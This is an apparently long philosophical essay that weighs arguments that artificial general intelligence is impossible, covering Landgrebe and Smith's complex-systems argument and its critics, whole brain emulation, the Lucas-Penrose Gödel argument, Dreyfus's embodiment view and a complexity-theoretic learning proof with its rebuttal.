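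People don't meet these standards either. Human drivers crash, so Rapaport would judge a self-driving car by whether it has fewer serious accidents than they do. If human drivers have 100 serious accidents over some distance and self-driving cars have 50, the cars are safer, even if 20 of those 50 are of new and peculiar kinds. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine with an inadequate model of language might miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. But people miss puns too, and they sometimes respond badly in an emergency.

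Rapaport even suggests that an AGI might need an imperfect model. He borrows the idea from Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to ignore some of the world, because an agent that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. In an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist could in principle describe the gas in her balloon atom by atom, but most of that information would only distract her from flying it.

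Rapaport's other objection concerns the word "cannot". He distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems, from the "Logical Cannot", the claim that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that decides, for any program and input, whether that program will stop. Such a program is provably impossible because its existence would lead to a contradiction.

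Rapaport finds no such proof about complex systems in the book, only statements about "any known type of mathematical model" and "any existing form of mathematics", and an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who supposedly ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. He points out that physicists might have been just as pessimistic about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

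Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their argument doesn't rely on any premise about perfection. They attribute the idea that it does to Rapaport's own fascination with perfection, noting that he uses the word or a related one 33 times. They say their claim is that human mathematics can't model any complex system, even the one behind a parrot's intelligence. They conclude that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

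The book's definition of an adequate model supports Landgrebe and Smith. As quoted in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), the definition requires that engineers be able to use the model to build something that meets their requirements, and it allows the model to be approximate as long as its errors don't matter for those requirements. So Rapaport is wrong to say that "adequate" means "perfect" to Landgrebe and Smith. They do seem to want near-perfection in the passages he quotes, but they could give up those passages and keep the definition.

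Whether Landgrebe and Smith could also keep their conclusion depends on the role of emulation in their argument. They might define success as emulation, or they might think emulation is the only way to achieve success. Emulation might also be inessential, if their real claim is that no useful model is possible at all.

### If exact emulation defines success

The argument would then be short:

1. A machine is an AGI only if it exactly emulates a human mind.
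2. Nobody can exactly emulate a human mind.
3. Therefore, nobody can build an AGI.

This argument is valid, and its second premise is plausible. But it depends mainly on the first premise, which has almost no support, since Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI doesn't mention copying. A bookkeeper can be intelligent without being an exact copy of any of her colleagues. Rapaport's objection is decisive against this version, but Landgrebe and Smith say it isn't their argument. It would also give them a conclusion that few AI researchers would want to dispute.

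### If emulation is the only means

Landgrebe and Smith argue in the book's opening pages that emulating the mind is the only way to build a machine with human abilities, that engineers need a predictive model to do this, and that nobody can obtain such a model. This argument is also valid, provided that the same standard of accuracy applies throughout.

Suppose an emulation's accuracy could be scored from 0 to 100, and an AGI needed a score of 70. If mathematicians could never get past 90, the limit wouldn't matter, but it would if they could never get past 60. So Landgrebe and Smith don't have to demand an exact emulation, but they do have to show that the limit is below the score an AGI needs, which takes more than a proof that nobody can reach 100.

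Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on the premise that emulation is the only way to achieve artificial general intelligence. They support this premise by rejecting the alternatives. In 2024 they stated a principle behind this, that engineers can build something that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.

This principle concerns the thing engineers are building. A calculator's designer has to predict what the calculator will do, not what goes on in a bookkeeper's head. Even if the principle is true, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason to think engineers must model a human before they can predict a machine with human abilities.

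Their own remarks also suggest that the principle is false. In the same reply, they quote Landgrebe on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says that designing such deep neural networks is "like alchemy", because engineers try out data and network designs until they find one that can handle the problem. Yet he considers AlphaFold a very impressive and useful achievement. If engineers arrived at it in this way, they had no model they could use to predict which design would work.

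Schulz and Hastings, two other contributors to the symposium, took Landgrebe and Smith to define a machine partly by the existence of a mathematical model that predicts and verifies its behaviour in any situation. Landgrebe and Smith denied this. They wrote that a machine needs some scheme for testing it, but that the scheme needn't be mathematical. Their example was the friction of car and aeroplane tyres during braking, for which they say no mathematical model exists. (Engineers do have formulas for tyre friction, but fit them to test results.) Rapaport had similarly pointed out that people build steam engines without being able to analyse them completely.

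Read charitably, these remarks are consistent with the principle, because Landgrebe and Smith regard a trained network as a very long equation whose parameters come from data. Such an equation is a mathematical model even if nobody understood the problem well enough to write it by hand. But then engineers can satisfy the principle by training and testing a network, and neither step requires emulating the human mind.

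Landgrebe and Smith would have to answer that training can't find a good enough equation for general intelligence. They make a similar point about AlphaFold, which does worse on proteins from families with no known structures. Their answer would be a testable claim about what a program can learn from past examples, but it wouldn't be a reason to think that emulation is the only way to achieve general intelligence.

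### Copying one mind or producing another

Even if emulation were the only way to build artificial general intelligence, Simon would still ask what engineers have to emulate. He uses the philosophers' distinction between a type, such as the hurricane, and its tokens, the individual hurricanes. Forecasters can't say exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves the way hurricanes do without matching any real one.

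An AGI needs human-level abilities, but it doesn't have to copy any particular person's mind. Simon grants for the sake of argument that an individual brain may be as unpredictable as a hurricane, at least when the person faces a hard choice with little information. A model of Simon's mind might then choose differently from him and so fail as a copy, but it might still be as intelligent as he is.

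Artificial neural networks have the same problem. If an engineer doesn't know the exact strength of every connection in a network, her copy may give different outputs for a few inputs, and those differences may lead to others until the two networks behave quite differently. She can still build another network of the same kind.

Simon compares machine intelligence with popular music in the 1980s. The SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler, placed its beats on a fixed grid, so it lacked the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. The Wu-Tang Clan still made music with it, though a sceptic might have said that this would require perfectly replicating a human drummer. A machine could likewise have human-level intelligence that isn't strictly human. As Simon admits, this doesn't show that such a machine is possible, only that failing to copy a person doesn't rule it out.

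Landgrebe and Smith don't seem to have answered this objection. In 2024 they replied to Simon about coping and about whether a computer can model a system unlike a computer, but they didn't discuss types and tokens. In their 2026 paper, they consider the simulation of "one brain" from its starting state, which is again a token.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that forecasters can simulate a typical hurricane only because they know roughly how hurricanes work, whereas nobody knows how a brain produces intelligence. This is probably their best reply, but it rests on present ignorance, so it supports only the Epistemic Cannot. They also joke that people can certainly create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. That counts against any general rule that creating a mind requires a model of one. Parents aren't engineers, but they produce new human minds without being able to predict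 any of them.

### How close a brain emulation has to be

Even people who want to emulate brains don't insist on exactness. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap for scanning a brain in detail and running a software model of it. They count a model as an emulation if it has all the relevant properties of the original, including its internal causal dynamics. The model may behave differently because of noise or chaos, as long as its behavior stays within the range expected of the original under the same conditions.

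Their reason is that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a model that starts in a slightly different state will eventually diverge from the real brain. By a strict definition, nobody can simulate such a system. But real brains are noisy, and people still think despite it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a "softer" standard, on which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. For example, if a real neuron fires anywhere from 9 to 11 milliseconds after receiving the same signal, a simulated neuron that is off by 0.1 milliseconds meets the standard because its error is smaller than the real neuron's normal variation.

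They distinguish nine levels of success:

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
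| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as doing all the tasks of a normally human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
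| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 4 and 5 correspond to Simon's type and token, and even level 5 doesn't require an exact copy. Someone who hopes to live on as software needs at least level 5 and probably level 6c. Someone who wants an AGI could stop at level 4, and an employer would mostly care about the job in level 6a.

Sandberg and Bostrom also think that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts change. They could then reproduce the brain's behaviour by running the model, even if they didn't know why the brain was intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith would object that the parts of an organism are complex systems too, so engineers couldn't model those either.

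Whether this matters depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on details at a much smaller scale. For example, a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without simulating the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulence lacks scale separation, since nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain, too, has no suitable scale below which details can be ignored.

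Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with cognition, and Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer. They point out that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the neurons, and they say the brain's electrical activity also has features of turbulence.

But turbulence in the brain is an obstacle only if thinking depends on its details. People can still multiply after running upstairs, even though running changes the flow of blood through their brains, so an emulation might need to model blood flow only as an average supply of oxygen to each region. Electrical activity is a harder case, and Simon notes that it is debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is. At the workshop that led to the roadmap, most experts thought an emulation would need a level of detail between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. Two thought less detail would be enough, and two thought more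 might be needed.

Chalmers uses this looser idea of emulation in an argument for human-level AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He uses "emulating the brain" to mean simulating its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. He also measures intelligence by behaviour for this argument, which makes the third premise almost true by definition.

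When Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine, they mean that nobody designed it as a logic system. Chalmers calls it a machine only in the sense that it consists of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, which a materialist can accept. Their substantive disagreement is over the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. But a computer would need the right data to do this, and Chalmers's claim doesn't show that anyone can collect it, so Landgrebe and Smith are right to challenge him here.

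Still, a proof that exact emulation is impossible wouldn't refute an argument that needs only approximate patterns of behaviour. The failure of all brain emulation wouldn't rule out AI either, since Chalmers mentions other routes, including machine learning and artificial evolution.

Brain emulation was still at an early stage in 2026. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method had yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Wiring maps were further along. In 2024 researchers published a map of the 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain, and in September 2026 they published one of a male's whole central nervous system. But 许 (2026) explains in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that such maps show how a nervous system is organised but not how it operates. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly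 that walks and grooms itself using simplified models of 139,255 neurons, though according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) it can't form memories. 许 also describes a model that connects a wiring map to a fly's 96 leg muscles. When researchers prompted it to turn, its simulated neurons showed activity like that of living flies. Some popular demonstrations achieved much less. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a virtual fly in a video game was overtrained on one music track and made little use of what it saw, and insists that "we have not uploaded flies". The best of these models may be approaching level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, but a fly has far fewer neurons than the roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

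This supports Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about emulation as a practical project. But the crude approximations of neurons in the fly models can reproduce some recognisable behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can emulate a complex system, even roughly.

### If no useful model is possible at all

Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply fits best with an argument that doesn't mention emulation:

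1. To build a machine that copes as well as people do, engineers need a good enough model of human intelligence or of the world it operates in.
2. Nobody can obtain a good enough model of either.
3. Therefore, nobody can build such a machine.

This argument is valid and doesn't require exactness, but it depends on the second premise. That premise has to mean that no model is good enough for general intelligence. It can't mean that models of complex systems are useless, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models, including language models, have their uses.

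Landgrebe and Smith define a model as adequate for AGI if engineers can use it to build an AGI. Their premise that no adequate model is possible is therefore close to their conclusion that nobody can build an AGI. The premise needs support that doesn't already assume that conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith look for that support in physics. They say physicists have shown that non-ergodic systems with changing sets of states cannot be modelled mathematically. Rapaport points out that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite, reject the idea that complex systems are incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith reply that the word there refers to lawful processes in nature, whose laws nobody can formulate comprehensively. They may be right about the word, but their reply rules out only a comprehensive model.

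In 2024 they also traced the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological. The book had claimed an impossibility that follows from mathematics itself. Human biology could stop people from finding a piece of mathematics that is nonetheless possible, just as dogs' biology stops them from learning algebra. Such a limit would also be hard to establish in advance, since people mostly have to try to discover something before they know whether they can.

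Landgrebe and Smith also argue in the book that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to be about how hard the calculation is, but it seems more natural to read it as a point about growing errors. Such errors ruin a long forecast made from a single starting point, but they matter much less if the forecaster keeps observing the system and updating the forecast.

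Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground. There may be good reasons to doubt that anyone can, but the exponential growth of errors isn't one of them, because looking often keeps the errors small. Suppose a babysitter can judge a toddler's position to within 1 centimetre, and that her error doubles every second she isn't looking. If she shuts her eyes for 10 seconds, her error grows to 10.24 metres. If she looks once a second, it never exceeds 2 centimetres.

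A well-known theorem seems to favour the other side. George Cybenko, and later Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a closed and bounded range of inputs. For any such function f and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range.

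If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, the universal approximation theorem seems to imply that some network could match it within any tolerance. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the problem isn't which functions networks can represent. But they point out that the theorem guarantees only that a network exists, not that training will find it. The theorem also covers only a fixed range of inputs and assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that complex systems meet either condition.

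The point about training seems right, and it is enough to show that the theorem does not imply AGI. The point about stability is weaker. A bookkeeper may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but her behaviour can still be a stable function if its input includes what happened to her in between.

How good a model has to be depends on how well people cope, which is the subject of Simon's other objection. He reconstructs an argument, which he finds mainly in the 2021 paper, that our brains aren't computers. According to this argument, people cope in a world full of complex systems, and if our brains were computers, they could do so only by adequately modelling some of those systems, which no computer can do. Simon considers the corresponding argument against AGI in his review of the book, and in both places he asks what "cope" means.

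If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of everything around her, people don't cope. They can't tell whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people alienate their friends by accident and elect con men. If coping means only doing as well as people actually do, then people cope, but often with simple rules of thumb that a computer could follow. So nobody has shown that a machine would need adequate models either.

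Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument has this flaw, but say that it is Simon's argument and invite him to fix it. One of their reasons for disowning it is that his version mentions an environmental niche. Humans have no niche, they say, because they can apply their intelligence to any subject at any place and time. (They also call Simon's first premise false, which is presumably a slip, since it says that nobody can adequately model some complex systems.)

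The concession weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument more than they suggest. Whether people have a niche doesn't matter, because we can ask how well they cope in any environment. Their definition of AGI includes a machine that copes about as adequately as people do, so they would have to show that no obtainable model is good enough even for a machine to cope that well. Non-ergodicity can make past experience misleading, but people rely on past experience too.

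### Whether a simulated brain would cope

Some critics argue from physics that a computer could do whatever a brain does. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) raised the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle against Landgrebe and Smith's book. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. His proposal implies that such a computer could in principle simulate the brain, if the brain is a finite physical system.

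In quantum mechanics, one gets the state of a closed system at time t by applying an operator U(t) to its starting state:

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H is the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy and determines how the system changes. The symbol i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature.

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. This is fair, but it gives us no reason to think that brains are an exception. They added that nobody can obtain the Hamiltonian and starting state of a brain. This is their best point, and it should discourage anyone hoping to build an AGI by simulating every particle in a brain, but it doesn't rule out a coarser emulation. As the reviewer in Astral Codex Ten notes, the brain does more than produce intelligence, and nobody knows how many of its processes engineers would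 have to emulate to get intelligence alone.

Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system", meaning one path through the states the system could be in.

But a living brain also follows only one trajectory, and it can still handle new situations. The babysitter who used cooking oil to free a boy's head from the banisters had never faced anything like it before. If an exact simulation of her brain had a suitable robot body and received the same sights and sounds, it would fetch the oil too.

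Landgrebe and Smith may be thinking of a simulation that replays a stretch of somebody's life, which would be no help in a new situation. But a simulation that used the rule by which the babysitter's brain changes could apply it to any signals from the senses, including ones she never received. If the boy had got his foot stuck in a bucket instead, the simulation would respond as she would have.

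Whether a person's brain contains a predictive model of its open environment doesn't matter here. If it does, an exact simulation of the brain contains the same model. If it doesn't, coping with that environment doesn't require such a model, so a machine doesn't need one either. Landgrebe and Smith seem closer to the second view, since they say the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation.

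As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith can't say that the simulation would lack something non-physical. They could say that it would lack a will or real understanding, but that wouldn't stop it from freeing the boy. Or they could say that a brain copes only with its own living body, which no robot could replace. Engineers would then have to simulate the body too, and would need even more data that nobody knows how to collect. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever have such a simulation, but not to think that it would fail to cope.

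## What other impossibility arguments require a machine to reproduce

Rapaport replied to Landgrebe and Smith that AI doesn't need a perfect copy of the mind. That reply doesn't answer every argument that machines can't equal people, because not all of them require exact emulation. It works well against the argument from Gödel's theorem, but less well against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that a machine would need something like a human body. It fails against a 2024 proof about machine learning, which requires only that a machine resemble people slightly more than it would by chance.

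### Seeing what a machine cannot prove

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a program can apply a consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, and the rules cover the basics, then they leave some true statements unproved. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

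1. Suppose that a machine, T, prints exactly those statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can see to be true.
2. She is sound, which means that she never takes a false statement to be true. So T is sound too.
3. Anyone who has T's program can write down a statement of arithmetic, G(T), that is true if and only if T never prints it.
4. If T printed G(T), then G(T) would be false, and T would have printed a falsehood. Since T is sound, it never prints G(T), so G(T) is true.
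5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, so she can see that G(T) is true.
6. Therefore, she can see the truth of a statement that T doesn't print, which contradicts step 1.

The fifth step is doubtful. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, imagines an experimenter who gives the mathematician a program and tells her that it computes her own answers. She can't conclude that G(T) is true, because she doesn't know that T is sound unless she knows that the experimenter is right. She can conclude only that G(T) is true *if* T computes her answers and she is sound. T could print that conditional too, so there is no contradiction.

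Savelyev stresses that this simple version isn't Penrose's. In Penrose's final version, the mathematician states what she would accept on the assumption that T computes her. This may avoid the problem if somebody can express that assumption precisely enough. Savelyev thinks that a repaired argument succeeds and requires only a limited part of a person's answers to be sound.

A reply from the philosopher C. H. Whiteley makes the result seem less impressive, even if the argument works. He offered a sentence that states, in effect, that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. The rest of us can see that the sentence is true, and Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but that hardly shows that we are cleverer than he is.

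The first step matters more here than the fifth. T has to print *exactly* what the mathematician can see to be true, so a single missing statement refutes the claim that it does. Suppose T prints every truth she will ever recognise except one, along with a billion that she would never have reached. The argument still succeeds, even though T would be very useful to mathematicians. Lucas accepted that machines are superior to minds in some respects and that the question on which they fail is rather trivial. He said that the issue was "whether they are the same".

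The second step is demanding in another way, because no actual mathematician is sound. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on axioms from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. But then T has to match an idealised mathematician, which real mathematicians would also fail to do.

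Turing had seen the problem before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems don't show how much intelligence a machine might display if nobody claimed it was infallible. We give human mathematicians another chance when they blunder while trying out new techniques, and Turing thought we should do the same for machines.

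His reply means the second step no longer applies to the machine. If T sometimes prints falsehoods, the argument doesn't rule out that it prints G(T) too. A machine that gets 995 of 1,000 hard questions right is better than a mathematician who gets 990, though neither is sound. In his 1950 paper, Turing also noted that a person might outdo one particular machine on its Gödel sentence, but nobody could outdo all machines at once. Another machine could have G(T) as an axiom, though it would have its own Gödel sentence.

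Savelyev's argument is against exact functional equivalence. He says that nothing in his paper rules out that, for any interrogator and any limited time, somebody could build a machine that wins the imitation game. The argument also does not rule out a machine that proves theorems no human has been able to prove.

Penrose wants to conclude more: that the gap reveals something about understanding in general, that the brain does something no computer can simulate, and that the difference would eventually show in behaviour. If so, physics as we know it is incomplete. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains the opposing view, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Deutsch's principle implies that a quantum computer could simulate the brain. An ordinary computer can simulate a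 quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Penrose has to deny some part of this, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed how new physics might operate in the brain.

Even if they are right, the Gödel argument shows a failure only on statements like G(T). Penrose would need another argument to show that a computer must also fail at something people want done, such as diagnosing an illness. If brains use some unknown physics, engineers might one day build a machine that uses it too.

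### A body like ours

Dreyfus was concerned with much more ordinary abilities. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), he asks how people notice what is relevant. If someone moves your kettle, a few of the things you know about your kitchen change and thousands don't, and you adjust without checking them all. Getting a program to do this is one form of the frame problem.

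The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested storing knowledge in "frames", such as one that lists what normally happens at a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed a second frame to do that, it would need a third to choose the second, and so on.

Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they respond directly to situations that already matter to them, rather than starting with meaningless facts. He considered several attempts to build machines on this principle, including Rodney Brooks's robots, which he complained respond only to fixed features of their surroundings.

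He was more hopeful about neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain. When a hungry rabbit sniffs and then finds a carrot, the experience strengthens certain connections in the part of its brain that processes smell. The next time it smells a carrot, its brain settles into a pattern of activity that reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, and the pattern changes if the smell comes to mean something else. A machine that worked this way wouldn't need to search a list of facts for the relevant ones.

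But what matters to a rabbit doesn't matter to us. Dreyfus concluded that for a machine to learn to act intelligently in our world, its designers would have to give it a model of "a body very much like ours". The model would have to include our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he thought the designers had no chance of building it.

This demand is large, but it doesn't require an exact model. People differ a great deal in their bodies and upbringing, and someone who has never been able to see or walk still lives in the human world. Dreyfus could therefore accept a rough model as long as it made roughly the right things matter to the machine, and a proof that nobody needs a perfect model wouldn't count against his argument.

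Dreyfus's argument depends on moving between two claims. The first is that a machine without a body like ours wouldn't find things significant in the way we do. This is plausible, and perhaps true by definition, since a cold beer can't be refreshing to something that never gets thirsty. The second is that such a machine couldn't act competently in our world. Dreyfus needs the second claim to reach a conclusion about performance, but it doesn't follow from the first.

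A vet, for example, can tell that a cow is in pain and what it needs, although she has no wish to eat grass. She knows what matters to cows, even if it doesn't matter to her in the same way. Dreyfus could reply that she also gets hungry and feels pain, so she can draw on her own experience. Similarly, a guide dog doesn't care whether its owner is late for work, but it has needs of its own, and people have bred and trained it to live with them.

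Language models are harder for Dreyfus to explain, because they have no bodies. Their replies sometimes miss what matters, but someone who asks for help with a broken boiler will often get a useful question about whether they can smell gas. The models learnt from text by people with bodies, who wrote at length about what can hurt them. Dreyfus might answer that replying to a message is much easier than dealing with a boiler, and his argument seems stronger for physical work and for anything people rarely put into words.

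Still, "a model of a body" can mean either a representation of a body or a reproduction of one. A robot that helps a frail man out of bed needs information about the pain in his left hip and which movements make it worse. It may well need a detailed model of his body, but it doesn't need a hip of its own or the ability to feel pain. But if the man wants company from someone who knows what it is like to grow old, the robot can't give him that, even if it lifts him well.

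### Slightly better than chance

Unlike Penrose, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do. They say they have proved that nobody can find such an algorithm by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour, b, that a human might display in it. The rest of the problem is as follows:

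- Each situation is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated situations can be.
- B is the finite set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that humans might display in situation s.
- K is the maximum length of the program that she can store.

Her task is to find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

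The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a machine that picks behaviours at random. δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small but must not be "negligible", meaning that for some fixed d, each is at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough.

Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours, of which a human might display 4. Random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program has to succeed 25.01 percent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², her method needs to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

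So the program only has to do slightly better than chance. It doesn't have to match any particular person, follow the same steps or avoid absurd behaviour in most situations.

### Why the proof says even this is too hard

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody gives you samples (x, y), in which x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. They promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size does so with a probability above

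1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. You have to say which. The second term shrinks extremely fast. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the choice is between a perfect program and programs no better than a coin toss.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, although it looks easy. Roughly, this means that the time it takes grows too quickly with n for any method to be practical. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years.

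Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some efficient method, M, solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that does noticeably better than chance. If not, M can't have found one, because there isn't one to find.
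5. The result of the test therefore tells you which case you are in, and you have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.
6. Nobody can do that, so M doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the result to capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also think it refutes the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can promise to find something without a practical way of looking for it.

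If the proof established all this, it would be a clear counterexample to the charge that impossibility arguments demand exact emulation. It sets a lower standard than almost any other argument about AGI, which makes it more threatening. The formula measures how closely a machine resembles people, not how well it performs, so a very good machine could in principle fail by doing only things no human would do. But most good behaviour is also something a human might do. Even the pocket calculator counts as human-like here, because plenty of people would get the same products, though the bookkeeper wouldn't. A machine that did most jobs as well as people would almost certainly beat chance by a wide margin, so an argument that rules out beating chance would rule out that machine too.

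In the proof, M learns only from the samples, whereas a program that learns chess by playing against itself, or mathematics by having a computer check its proofs, gets information from somewhere else. The proof doesn't show that this kind of learning is intractable, because it wouldn't help with Perfect-vs-Chance, which provides no game to play and no proofs to check.

### Whose behaviour the proof is about

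The main objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that D means two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a program can efficiently draw samples.

The difference matters in the second step, where M receives samples that may have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on these samples, in which case no contradiction arises. To derive one, they have to assume that M can learn from any such distribution, which is a much greater ability than learning to behave like a human. It was no surprise that no efficient method has this greater ability,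 because computer scientists have accepted something like that claim since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows what is wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics seems to prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. Yet neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The same reasoning would even show that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

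A learning method that can't learn every possible behaviour may still be able to learn human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people who speak English mostly produce English sentences. A method can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, that suits this structure, just as the bias of convolutional networks suits photographs.

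An earlier precedent is Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tiny neural network, with two hidden units and one output unit, can classify a given set of examples correctly. Roughly, this means that no efficient method works in every case, under the usual assumptions. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this worst-case result doesn't make every practical case hard. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of connections. The result does support Landgrebe and Smith's more modest point that training can fail to find a good network even when one exists.

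According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij's comments suggest that the requirement that the distribution D be efficiently sampleable matters because it excludes some distributions. But it doesn't exclude enough. A program can easily produce gibberish that no human would utter, or the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern from a learner.

A better defence might be that human behaviour contains such hard cases. People can follow almost any instructions if they have a pencil and paper, so perhaps some of what they do is as hard to learn as anything a computer does. Guerzhoy finds this unproved. Learning becomes easier if the data include the working on paper, and if they don't, the problem may become hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, a machine can't learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but this doesn't count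 against its intelligence, since other people can't predict them either.

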